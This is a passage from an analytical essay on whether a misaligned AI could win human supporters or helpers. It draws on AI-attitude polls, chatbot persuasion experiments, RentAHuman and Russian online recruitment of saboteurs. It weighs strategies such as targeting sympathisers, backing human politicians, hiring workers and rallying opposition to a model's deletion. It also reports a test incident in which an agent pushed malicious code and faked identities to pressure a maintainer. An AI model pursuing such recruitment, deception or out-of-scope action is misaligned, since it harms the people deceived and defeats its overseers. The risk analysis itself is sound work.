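In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Max Roser of the research site Our World in Data compared five random-sample surveys about AI, because small changes in wording can move a poll's answers a long way (Roser, 2026). All five had more negative answers than positive ones, though wording did affect the results. Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The middle option, "equally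 both", drew 37 per cent, while 52 per cent were more concerned and 9 per cent more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). In 2021 the concerned had outnumbered the excited by only about two to one. Across the five surveys, the strong feelings were nearly all negative. In an Ipsos survey, for example, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent "extremely good".

These polls also don't reveal a social group that an AI could count on for support. Pew found that 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and only about one in ten in either party were more excited than concerned. YouGov found that majorities in every age group thought AI was moving too quickly, although adults under 45 were somewhat more relaxed. An AI would have to win sympathisers one at a time, whereas Renamo could win over a people and its chiefs together.

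Some of the hostility is directed at the people who build and use AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A misaligned AI might be able to exploit this distrust by presenting itself as the victim of a company that the public already dislikes, or by leaking that company's secrets. Renamo similarly gained followers by burning villages that Frelimo had forced on people. I expect the AI would win some attention but very few helpers, because most people who distrust the companies presumably also want humans to stay in control.

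### Warmer opinion abroad

Attitudes toward AI differ by region, so the American figures can't stand for the world. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), based on surveys in 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were on average more excited about AI products and more likely to see benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Across all the countries, excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, and often felt by the same people. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Britain as English-speaking countries that are gloomy about AI.

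Gallup found even more goodwill toward AI. In 34 of 37 countries, more adults felt positive about AI than negative, and in 25 of them, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

This weakens the claim that an AI would face hostile people everywhere. Guerrillas depend on the people who live where they fight, whereas an AI could write to people in Latin America as easily as to people in Ohio. But the questions were about a technology. Someone who likes a translation app or hopes AI will improve their medical care has not said they want an AI to win a conflict with humans, which is what popular support would mean here. They might even be angrier than a sceptic to learn that the app had been deceiving its makers.

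### People who think an AI could be wronged

The most likely sympathisers are people who believe that an AI can feel or that it deserves legal protection. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, asks Americans about these beliefs in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, 2025) combines waves from 2021 and 2023, with 3,500 respondents in total. In 2023, one adult in five believed that some existing AI systems were sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI.

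The same survey shows that supporting rights for a sentient AI has little to do with taking its side. In 2023, 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI. That figure and the 38 per cent add up to more than 100, so some Americans must want both rights for a sentient machine and a ban on building one. These views are consistent, just as a person can oppose breeding animals for laboratories but want the existing ones treated well.

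In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 838 US adults and 582 AI researchers related questions. In both groups, more people supported than opposed welfare protections for AI systems with subjective experience, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Majorities of both groups also thought that such systems should behave ethically and be held accountable. Their sympathy was therefore conditional, and an AI secretly working against people would not meet the conditions.

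Supporters of AI rights could still give a misaligned AI political protection. Suppose a developer plans to delete a model after discovering that it has been deceiving staff. People who think the model might be sentient could ask a court to stop the deletion, or press the developer to store the model's files instead. They could do this without approving of anything the model had done, just as lawyers who oppose the death penalty need not admire their clients.

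### People who would welcome a successor

A few writers go further and think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants, and that people could step aside as parents do when their children grow up. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that this replacement is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting out of fear. Daniel Faggella, a writer and entrepreneur, says the goal of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future.

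In *The Artilect War* (2005), the computer scientist Hugo de Garis imagined such views leading to war. He predicted that humanity would split between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would kill to prevent it. Of the groups described in this literature, the Cosmists come closest to being a human following for an AI.

It is hard to say how many people think this way. The 1 or 2 per cent of Americans who say AI is developing too slowly are a poor guide, since most of them may just want new medicines or a richer country. Accepting succession in principle also doesn't oblige anyone to help whichever AI asks. Faggella's argument depends on the successor being worthy, and he has called for international governance to stop companies racing to build an unworthy one. A person who took that test seriously would want to examine a misaligned AI closely before helping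 it, though the AI might pass by lying.

### People who would hand over decisions

Many more people might let an AI decide things because it is convenient or because they think it decides well. In the AP-NORC poll, 10 per cent had used or planned to use AI to help decide whom to vote for. In a Quinnipiac poll reported by TechSpot, 15 per cent said they would take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, while 80 per cent said they would not. These people are not political supporters of AI, but someone who already takes instructions from software at work may carry out a harmful one without noticing anything unusual, and could be more useful to a misaligned AI than an admirer.

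In November 2026, AI industry leaders argued publicly about how far such delegation should go. Axios, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

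Anthropic responded that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

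Even on Axios's account, these employees were talking about people choosing to give power to systems they had reason to trust, not about hiding a system that had tricked its developer. Such a trick would be good evidence that the system deserved no power at all. The report still matters because an engineer at an AI company may be able to copy a model's files or switch off a monitor, which is far more than a sympathetic shopkeeper could do for an AI. The opinions of the few thousand people with that kind of access could matter more than those of the other 265 million American adults, and we can learn almost nothing about them from national polls. They are also the people most likely to catch a misaligned AI and report it.

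### The case for knowing helpers

Some people who discuss AI risk online argue that the field has neglected humans who would knowingly help a hostile AI. In most scenarios, the AI acts alone or tricks people who would stop helping if they knew its aims. These commentators distinguish two kinds of knowing helper. Some would agree with the AI's aims, perhaps because they think its rule would be better than the present order. Others would care about the AI itself, whatever its aims, as some users already care about a chatbot companion.

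Human support for an AI is supposed to have two consequences. A safeguard that requires an authorised person to approve a dangerous step gives no protection if that person wants the AI to succeed. And if part of the public sides with the AI, governments may argue among themselves when they should be acting. An AI that talks to a large share of humanity would also be well placed to identify its supporters.

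It seems hard to deny that such people exist. Spies have worked for hostile powers out of conviction or love, and some gave away secrets that their own countries depended on. But the argument includes no estimate of how many people would help, and its examples are mostly people who enjoy, or fall in love with, a machine. None of them had to risk prison for it. The AI's aims are also a problem for recruiting the first kind of helper, because an aim that its developers and users would reject is likely to repel most other people too, once they understand it.

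### What 2 per cent comes to

In an Ipsos poll, 2 per cent of American adults said that AI is extremely good for society, which would be about 5.3 million of the country's roughly 265 million adults. Renamo, by comparison, fought a war with about 20,000 soldiers. The 2 per cent happens to match the share that Lawrence wanted in his striking force.

| Answer | Share of US adults | Millions of people |
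|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely good for society | 2% | 5.3 |
| AI is developing too slowly | 1–8% | 2.7–21 |
| Have used or may use AI to decide a vote | 10% | 27 |
| Would work for an AI supervisor | 15% | 40 |
| Some AI systems are already sentient (2023) | 20% | 53 |
| Sentient AI should have legal rights (2023) | 38% | 101 |
| Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 38% | 101 |

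The smallest figures are the least reliable. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 people, so its 2 per cent represents about 50 respondents, and a few dozen careless or joking answers could account for much of it. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for because they are especially prone to such answers. One such poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but 3 per cent did when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel.

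People can also tell a pollster they like AI without risking anything. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. A quarter of all the voters thought so but didn't name AI as one of their two most important issues, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought so and did name it. If people who expect extinction mostly don't let it affect their politics, people who merely like AI are unlikely to risk their jobs for it.

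The number of active supporters therefore depends almost entirely on what fraction of the 5.3 million would act. If one in 1,000 did, an AI would have 5,300 helpers in the United States. One in 100,000 would give it 53, a few more than Guevara's band had at its peak. No poll can distinguish between these two cases, and either number could be dangerous if it included the right people. So step 2 is too strong if it means that nobody leans towards an AI, but it is more plausible if it means that these people don't form a community. The Tutsi refugees who supported the Rwandan Patriotic Front had relatives and a lost home in common, and the Macuane had chiefs. The 5.3 million are scattered, have no leaders and mostly don't know who the others are, so they can neither shelter a helper nor put pressure on a neighbour to keep quiet.

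### The people in between

About 2 per cent of Americans think AI is extremely good for society, and about 38 per cent are very concerned that it could threaten human survival. If an AI approached Americans at random, it would have to contact about 5,000 people to find 100 sympathisers, and about 1,900 of those people would be very concerned. If one in twenty of the 1,900 reported the approach, the authorities would receive 95 reports.

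A hostile majority protects people much less from an AI that can choose whom it talks to. Suppose the AI could use people's posts or conversations to decide whom to approach, so that one in four of the people it approached was sympathetic and only one in ten was very concerned. It would find its 100 sympathisers among 400 people, of whom 40 were very concerned, and the same rate of reporting would produce two reports.

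Both calculations assume that people realise an AI has contacted them, but many would mistake the message for spam or fraud. They also assume that worried people would report it, although Jain's poll suggests that people who worry about AI often do nothing about it. But reporting takes far less commitment than campaigning or changing a vote, and the person reporting would usually have less to fear than an Iraqi who telephoned the Coalition. Even people who are not worried about AI might report a strange request because their employer requires it.

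Hostility could also help people find a hidden AI. Quinnipiac found that 72 per cent of Americans would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65 per cent in March. Much of that opposition is about electricity bills, but neighbours who already resent a data centre are more likely to ask why it is using so much power, and a local official who answers to them has a reason to find out.

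## Persuasion: what experiments with chatbots show

An AI that found its scattered sympathisers would still have to turn them into helpers, and step 3 of the argument is that it could not. Conversation is the cheapest way to try. Since the end of 2024, about 100,000 people have taken part in experiments in which a chatbot tried to change their minds. Most of these experiments measured opinions, but some also measured what people did next. Three of the main studies have the same lead author, Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute.

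### How far one conversation moves an opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models, then rated the statements again. The models ranged from small ones that anyone can download to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' average rating afterwards and that of a control group whom no chatbot had tried to persuade.

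The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points. A version from August 2024 moved it by 8.6. The two were probably about the same size, so the difference came from how OpenAI had refined them after their initial training. By comparison, using ten times as much computing power in the initial training added about 1.6 points.

The researchers also trained a scoring model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent only that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The scoring model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the small model did not do this alone. But the result suggests that someone without a leading company's resources could build a strong persuader.

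Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which counts against the popular idea that an AI would win people over by finding each person's weak spot. Supplying many facts worked much better. Models told to rely on information moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their experiences, did worse than those told only to persuade. The experiments did not test the effect of choosing whom to approach, which could matter far more to an AI looking for sympathisers.

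Fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of the chatbots' claims as accurate, but for the newer version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78 per cent to 62 when it was told to rely on information. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every persuasive feature they had tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

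Opinions about well-known politicians should be harder to shift than opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

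Cornell University, where two of the researchers work, published the main figures when the study came out. Among some 2,300 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Lin and colleagues note that these effects are larger than those of typical video adverts.

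About a third of the effect lasted more than a month. The models had instructions to be truthful, but in all three countries those arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia.

The American result is probably the best guide to how people would respond to an AI that had turned against its makers. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, and a few minutes of messages barely changed their views. Most people have thought much less about, say, the rules for facial recognition, so they have fewer existing opinions to change. But a majority of Americans already worry about AI, and an AI that deceived its developer would be front-page news, so anyone it approached would probably already have an opinion of it.

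### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Guerrilla movements have always had talented speakers, so an AI's persuasive ability would be new only if it exceeded theirs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders, including debaters and canvassers, in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

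| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Any benefit was too small for the researchers to rule out chance. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

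The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced almost 300 words in less than a second. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

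Being able to supply more facts than a person can is useful in a debate about tax. It would help an AI much less in persuading an engineer to secretly copy a file, since the engineer's main worry would be prison, and more facts would not remove that worry.

The change in opinion also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A farmer who hides guerrillas has to stay convinced for as long as they are in the district. An AI could talk to its helpers every day, which no guerrilla organiser could do, but these experiments cannot show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or people stop listening.

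### What people did afterwards

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 adults in Britain to sign real petitions for causes such as protecting trees, nuclear disarmament and allowing asylum seekers to work. After about seven minutes of conversation, anyone willing to sign had to open a separate website, enter a name and email address and agree to receive updates from the campaign. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

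Changing people's opinions and getting them to act turned out to be different tasks. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the methods raised it by 23.7 points. Across models and instructions, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. That finding is weak by itself, because they had only 15 conditions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate link.

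Better evidence comes from comparing whose opinions changed with who signed. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition. Signing rose mainly among people who already had, so the chatbots gained signatures mostly by getting sympathisers to act on a view they already held.

This makes the few Americans who think AI is extremely good for society more important than such a small group would otherwise be. If an AI could talk to all 5.3 million of them and raise signing by 20 percentage points, it would gain about a million signatures. A petition of that size against deleting a model could give the model real political protection. This estimate is high, because the experimenters paid people to hold the conversation, whereas most people can close a chat window whenever they like. Protecting trees is also an easier cause to support than protecting a machine that has deceived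 its owners.

In the last experiment of the study that tested professional canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence, although the canvassers' firm had collected money for that charity for seven years. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another pound and detected no effect from either kind of conversation.

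All these acts were easy and safe. Signing a petition takes a minute and leads to some unwanted email, and participants in the donation experiment could lose at most a pound that the researchers had just given them. Someone who lends an AI a bank account or hides a server for it could lose their career or go to prison.

### Asking on its own behalf

Knowing that a machine is speaking seems to be a small obstacle to persuasion when the machine argues for someone else's cause. In the election experiments, people knew that an AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, and it still swayed them. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The experiments against debaters and canvassers don't settle this, because the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

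In the experiments described here, the researchers chose the cause, and the beneficiary was a politician, a policy or a campaign group. A misaligned AI looking for knowing supporters would have to argue for its own cause. People who signed the Woodland Trust's petition did not have to trust the chatbot very much, because they could trust the Woodland Trust. If an AI asked people to save it from deletion, they would have reason to doubt what it said because it stood to benefit, and no respected organisation would vouch for it.

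An AI could hide behind a respectable cause. That might bring in money or signatures, but the donors and signers would support the cause and not the AI, so their support would be weak evidence against step 3.

In one famous case, a person took a risk for an AI that seemed to speak on its own behalf. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, decided that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He published conversations in which it described itself as a person, and told Wired magazine that he had invited a lawyer to his house because LaMDA had asked for one. Google put him on leave and then dismissed him.

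LaMDA was far less capable than the models of 2026, and nobody had designed it to recruit anyone. But Lemoine's job was to test it, so he had spent much more time with it than any participant in these experiments. He also acted in the open, on behalf of a system he thought harmless. He might have behaved very differently if he had caught it deceiving Google. Many of his colleagues had access to the same chatbot and did not reach the same conclusion.

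### Why believers stay at home

The sociologist Doug McAdam studied the difference between agreeing with a cause and taking risks for it in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986). In 1964 American civil rights groups recruited students, most of them white and from the North, to spend the summer in Mississippi registering Black voters and teaching. In June, as the first volunteers arrived, members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers. McAdam found the volunteers' application forms and compared 720 people who went with 239 who were accepted but withdrew.

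Both groups had written about the cause with conviction. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had already done more civil rights work, and had more close friends among the other volunteers. A student whose friends were going would have had to explain to them why he was staying behind, and he would not have faced the danger alone if he went.

The comparison shows that belief was not enough to make applicants go. It does not show that belief was unimportant, because everyone who applied was a believer, so belief could hardly explain who went and who stayed. In a later study of the same applicants, McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen (1993) found that personal ties drew people in mainly when they reinforced an identity the person already valued. For example, a friend in the movement mattered more to someone who saw himself as a committed Christian and had friends who thought the same faith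 called them to Mississippi.

On this evidence, a chatbot that moves opinion by 13 points produces, at best, more applicants. Similarly, the victories of Guevara's band made it famous among peasants, but they still did not join. An AI would also have to supply the friends, or find people who act without them.

In *Recruiting Strangers and Friends* (1995), James Jasper and Jane Poulsen found that animal rights groups recruited many people who knew nobody in the movement, often by showing them shocking pictures. In *The Importance of Being Asked* (2000), Federico Varese and Meir Yaish studied a much more dangerous choice, whether to rescue Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe. They found that people were far more likely to help if someone asked them directly. This must be partly because fugitives asked those who seemed likely to agree. But an AI could choose whom to ask in the same way, and it could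 ask many more people than a fugitive could.

Small changes in average opinion might also matter at the extremes. Suppose people's willingness to take risks for an AI follows a bell curve, and only those at least four standard deviations above the average would take them. That is about 3 people in 100,000. A conversation that raised everyone's willingness by half a standard deviation would increase the number to 23 in 100,000, more than seven times as many. If only a seventh of the shift lasted through the following months, as in the experiment with debaters and canvassers, the number would fall back to about 4.

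This calculation assumes that a conversation changes people's willingness to take risks as much as it changes their opinions. The petition experiments and McAdam's study of volunteers both give reasons to doubt that. Still, an AI that talked to millions of people would not need to change the average person much.

An AI could also try to create the missing ties. In the online discussion of the essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one commenter imagines a likeable AI that brings together a handful of capable people who would never otherwise have co-operated. They would trust one another because they all trusted the AI. They would have friends in the cause, as McAdam's volunteers did, and might also grow attached to the AI, as some users of chatbot companions do.

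But each helper introduced to the others is another person who could inform on them. If each helper has a 2 per cent chance of informing in any month, one helper working alone has a 78 per cent chance of keeping the secret for a year. Five who know about one another have a 30 per cent chance. Friendship would have to cut each person's monthly risk to 0.4 per cent for the five to be as safe as the one. Close groups can be that loyal, but their members have usually grown up or faced danger together, and an AI would be starting with strangers.

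### One decision by one person

A change of mind that fades within months may be enough if the AI needs only a single decision, such as an official approving a shipment or an engineer granting access to a system. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this danger for people who audit AI systems, whose judgement a misaligned AI would have good reason to influence.

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get such a decision from a real person. UK AISI was testing how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. The models had internet access, and the developers' filters against misuse were turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent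 to deceive people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

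In this incident, the agent won no real supporters but invented some so that one person would think others wanted the code approved. That is much easier than building a following, but it works only until someone checks. The maintainer's caution was enough this time, though the institute warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

### Borrowing a human leader

An AI might avoid most of these difficulties by helping a human politician gain power. Followers would trust the politician, who could meet them, share their background and make promises in person. They would not need to know that an AI was involved. Renamo gained its following among the Macuane in a similar way, through chiefs whom people already obeyed.

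*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes this case for a superintelligent AI. It argues that because some people have taken control of whole countries, an AI only slightly better at politics than they were could help someone else do it. The AI could back many people at once and give more help to those who made progress. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could also wait for a crisis. Once one of its candidates ruled a country, he could order people to build whatever the AI needed to manage without them.

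The essay draws its examples from people who succeeded, though it notes that most people with such ambitions fail, and it proposes that the AI back many candidates. If 1,000 candidates each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of taking power, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. But each candidate could also expose the AI. If each had only a 1 per cent chance of doing so, also independently, the probability that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. This risk would be lower if the candidates thought they were using an ordinary political adviser, but the AI would then have no hold over a candidate who won.

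Even a candidate who knows his sponsor may not stay loyal. In April 1917 the German government, which was at war with Russia, helped Lenin return there from exile in Switzerland, hoping he would weaken the country. Within a year he had made the peace Germany wanted, but his government then supported revolutionaries in Germany. If an AI put a ruler in power, that ruler would have an army and a police force, and could cut off the AI's electricity.

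The essay was a reply to a friend who held that societies adapt. On this view, people who want power already compete so hard that few easy ways to get it remain, and when someone finds a new trick, others notice and resist. A population that has seen one kind of manipulation becomes harder to manipulate in the same way, whereas software stays vulnerable until somebody repairs it.

The experiments give this objection mixed support. Eight hours of coaching did not clearly make the debaters more persuasive, and labels did not make readers more resistant, so individuals may adapt slowly. Institutions can change their rules faster. After the July incident, UK AISI began tightening control of internet access during tests and adding monitoring that could stop an agent mid-action. Hackenburg and colleagues also expect platforms to demand more proof of identity as AI improves, which would keep a persuasive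 AI from reaching much of its target audience.

Rivals would have AI advisers too. A campaign that gains 13 points from a conversation gains little overall if its opponent uses an equally good model to talk to the same voters. This would remove much of an AI's advantage if the competing models came from different developers and did not work together. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when both sides use the best systems, influence passes to whoever controls those systems, because the supplier can decide what its models will argue for. If the supplier had lost control of a misaligned model, the model would have that influence. It could advise both candidates in an election, so it would not need to guess which would win.

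## Payment: RentAHuman and saboteurs hired online

An AI that could not win supporters might hire helpers instead, since people can work for an employer they don't like. Since February 2026, the website RentAHuman has let software hire people for errands. Russia and North Korea have paid people abroad to break the law for handlers they never met. These cases give some idea of what an AI could hire people to do, how much it would cost and how long they would stay quiet.

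### A website where software hires people

Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened RentAHuman on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how it works. People list their location, skills and hourly rate. An AI agent connected to the site can search the list and message someone, or advertise a task and wait for applications. The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof of the job, often a photograph, and the agent accepts it.

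Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Posters had submitted 99 of them through connections built for software rather than through the ordinary web page. The median price was $25 per worker. One listing can have places for hundreds of workers, and the 303 together offered 12,049 places.

Many more people applied for this work than got it. The paper's text gives a total of 50,953 applications, but its breakdown by channel adds up to 29,953. The lower figure also fits the paper's statement that 5.3 per cent of views led to an application, so the higher one is probably an error.

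Another figure in the paper makes the market look far busier than it was. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the 303 listings, or 97 per cent, were filled or partly filled. But they also attribute 194 of those 295 to nine listings, so the 295 must be places for workers, not listings. On that reading, employers had filled about 2.4 per cent of the places on offer, though another table in the paper puts the rate at 0.8 per cent. Counted by status, 85 of the 303 listings were completed, assigned to someone or partly filled.

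Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 had no worker place filled, because an employer can close a listing whether or not anyone got the job. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some employers got work done without paying for it. One of the pair applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but got no reply and no money. One test can't establish how common this is, and some employers may simply have lost interest.

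Some listings sought help with fraud or deception, including eight for opening online accounts in bulk and four for posing as another person at work. Other listings that the researchers marked as a security concern looked harmless, such as a request to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Seven simple screening rules would have caught 51 suspicious listings with one false alarm. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so the rules would do worse on new ones. Still, a marketplace could look for dangerous employers without waiting for a worker to report them.

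### Who is really hiring?

A listing that arrives through a programmatic channel may come from a person rather than an AI acting on its own. A person can write a short script that posts twenty advertisements, or tell a chatbot connected to the site to hire someone. An AI agent might also decide by itself to hire a person while working on a larger job. The site would record all three in much the same way.

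Mehta and Deshkumar found signs that software did much of the posting. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Some listings told workers to send results to an address that exists only on the poster's own computer, which a program running there could reach but a worker couldn't. Another account, "Bubo Dangerson", offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body." These signs are good evidence of automation, but they don't show who wanted the work done. An AI agent could also use the ordinary web page and pass for a person. The 99 listings are therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for autonomous agents.

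In the best-documented hirings, people were closely involved in what the agent did. Wilkins's *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a...* follows an agent called Lobsty Klawfman, which in March 2026 offered a Mexican content creator $270 to release a lobster into the sea. Its anonymous handlers said the idea and nearly all the decisions were the agent's. But the agent could not see pictures, so the handlers told it what the worker had sent, including that his video missed the moment of release. The agent then scolded him. He complained publicly that he had worked for two days without being paid, while the handlers said they had sent the money.

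The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered himself for hire at $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. No agent contacted him, so he applied for jobs himself. One agent offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

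### Plenty of workers, few jobs

RentAHuman had 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening. By 11 March it had more than 590,000, and Tani told Becher that they had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Even if each job went to a different person, fewer than one worker in 100 had found work. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* cites the platform's figure of 776,000 workers by July. In early December RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles, so growth had almost stopped. By then it also presented itself as a service for human customers who want someone to inspect a shop or collect a parcel.

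The start-up reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, according to Liteplo's profile on the *RentAHuman* page published by its investor, Y Combinator. Becher reports that workers could pay $9.99 a month for a verified account. About 2,000 such subscriptions would account for all of that revenue, so the site's first income may have come more from people looking for work than from agents hiring them.

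*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) gives a newer count. Searches of RentAHuman and a rival on 31 May returned 981 listings, of which 531 had already been cancelled. Removing advertisements that offered no task left 779. The platforms labelled 72 of these as posted by an agent or bot and 676 as posted by a human. The 72 were posted under only 20 displayed names.

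YeckehZaare counted labels, which users or platforms assign, while Mehta and Deshkumar counted posting channels, so the two studies don't show that the share of AI employers has fallen from a third to a tenth since February. In February the site labelled nearly every listing "human", including all 99 from programmatic channels. Neither study shows how many listings came from an AI that nobody had told to hire.

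Three-quarters of the agent-or-bot listings were for tasks in the physical world, compared with 45 per cent of the human ones, as one would expect if software hires people for what it cannot do. But much of the difference came from research fieldwork posted under a few names. Both kinds of employer also asked for proof, with photographs required in 37 per cent of the 779 listings and proof of identity in 31 per cent. An employer who can't visit has little choice but to ask for it, though the worker could later give each photograph and message to the police.

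The rivals were nearly empty. One had a single listing in May and another had none. An AI that relied on this kind of market would therefore depend mostly on one company, which has a staff of three, according to Y Combinator. The company already turns some people away. The lawyer who wrote about it for JURIST signed up from Iran and learned that its jobs were not available there.

### Saboteurs hired by message

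Russia has taken the same idea further. Its intelligence services and people working for them recruit strangers in Europe through messaging apps such as Telegram, give them instructions and promise them money. The recruits often know their employer only by a username.

In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held goods for Ukraine, including satellite equipment. The organiser, Dylan Earl, was a 20-year-old from Leicestershire who had used Telegram to contact accounts linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. He and another man, Jake Reeves, recruited the arsonists. The fire did about £1 million of damage. According to evidence at the trial, Earl's handler complained that the men had acted too soon and disputed the payment. One of the arsonists had filmed the fire on his phone.

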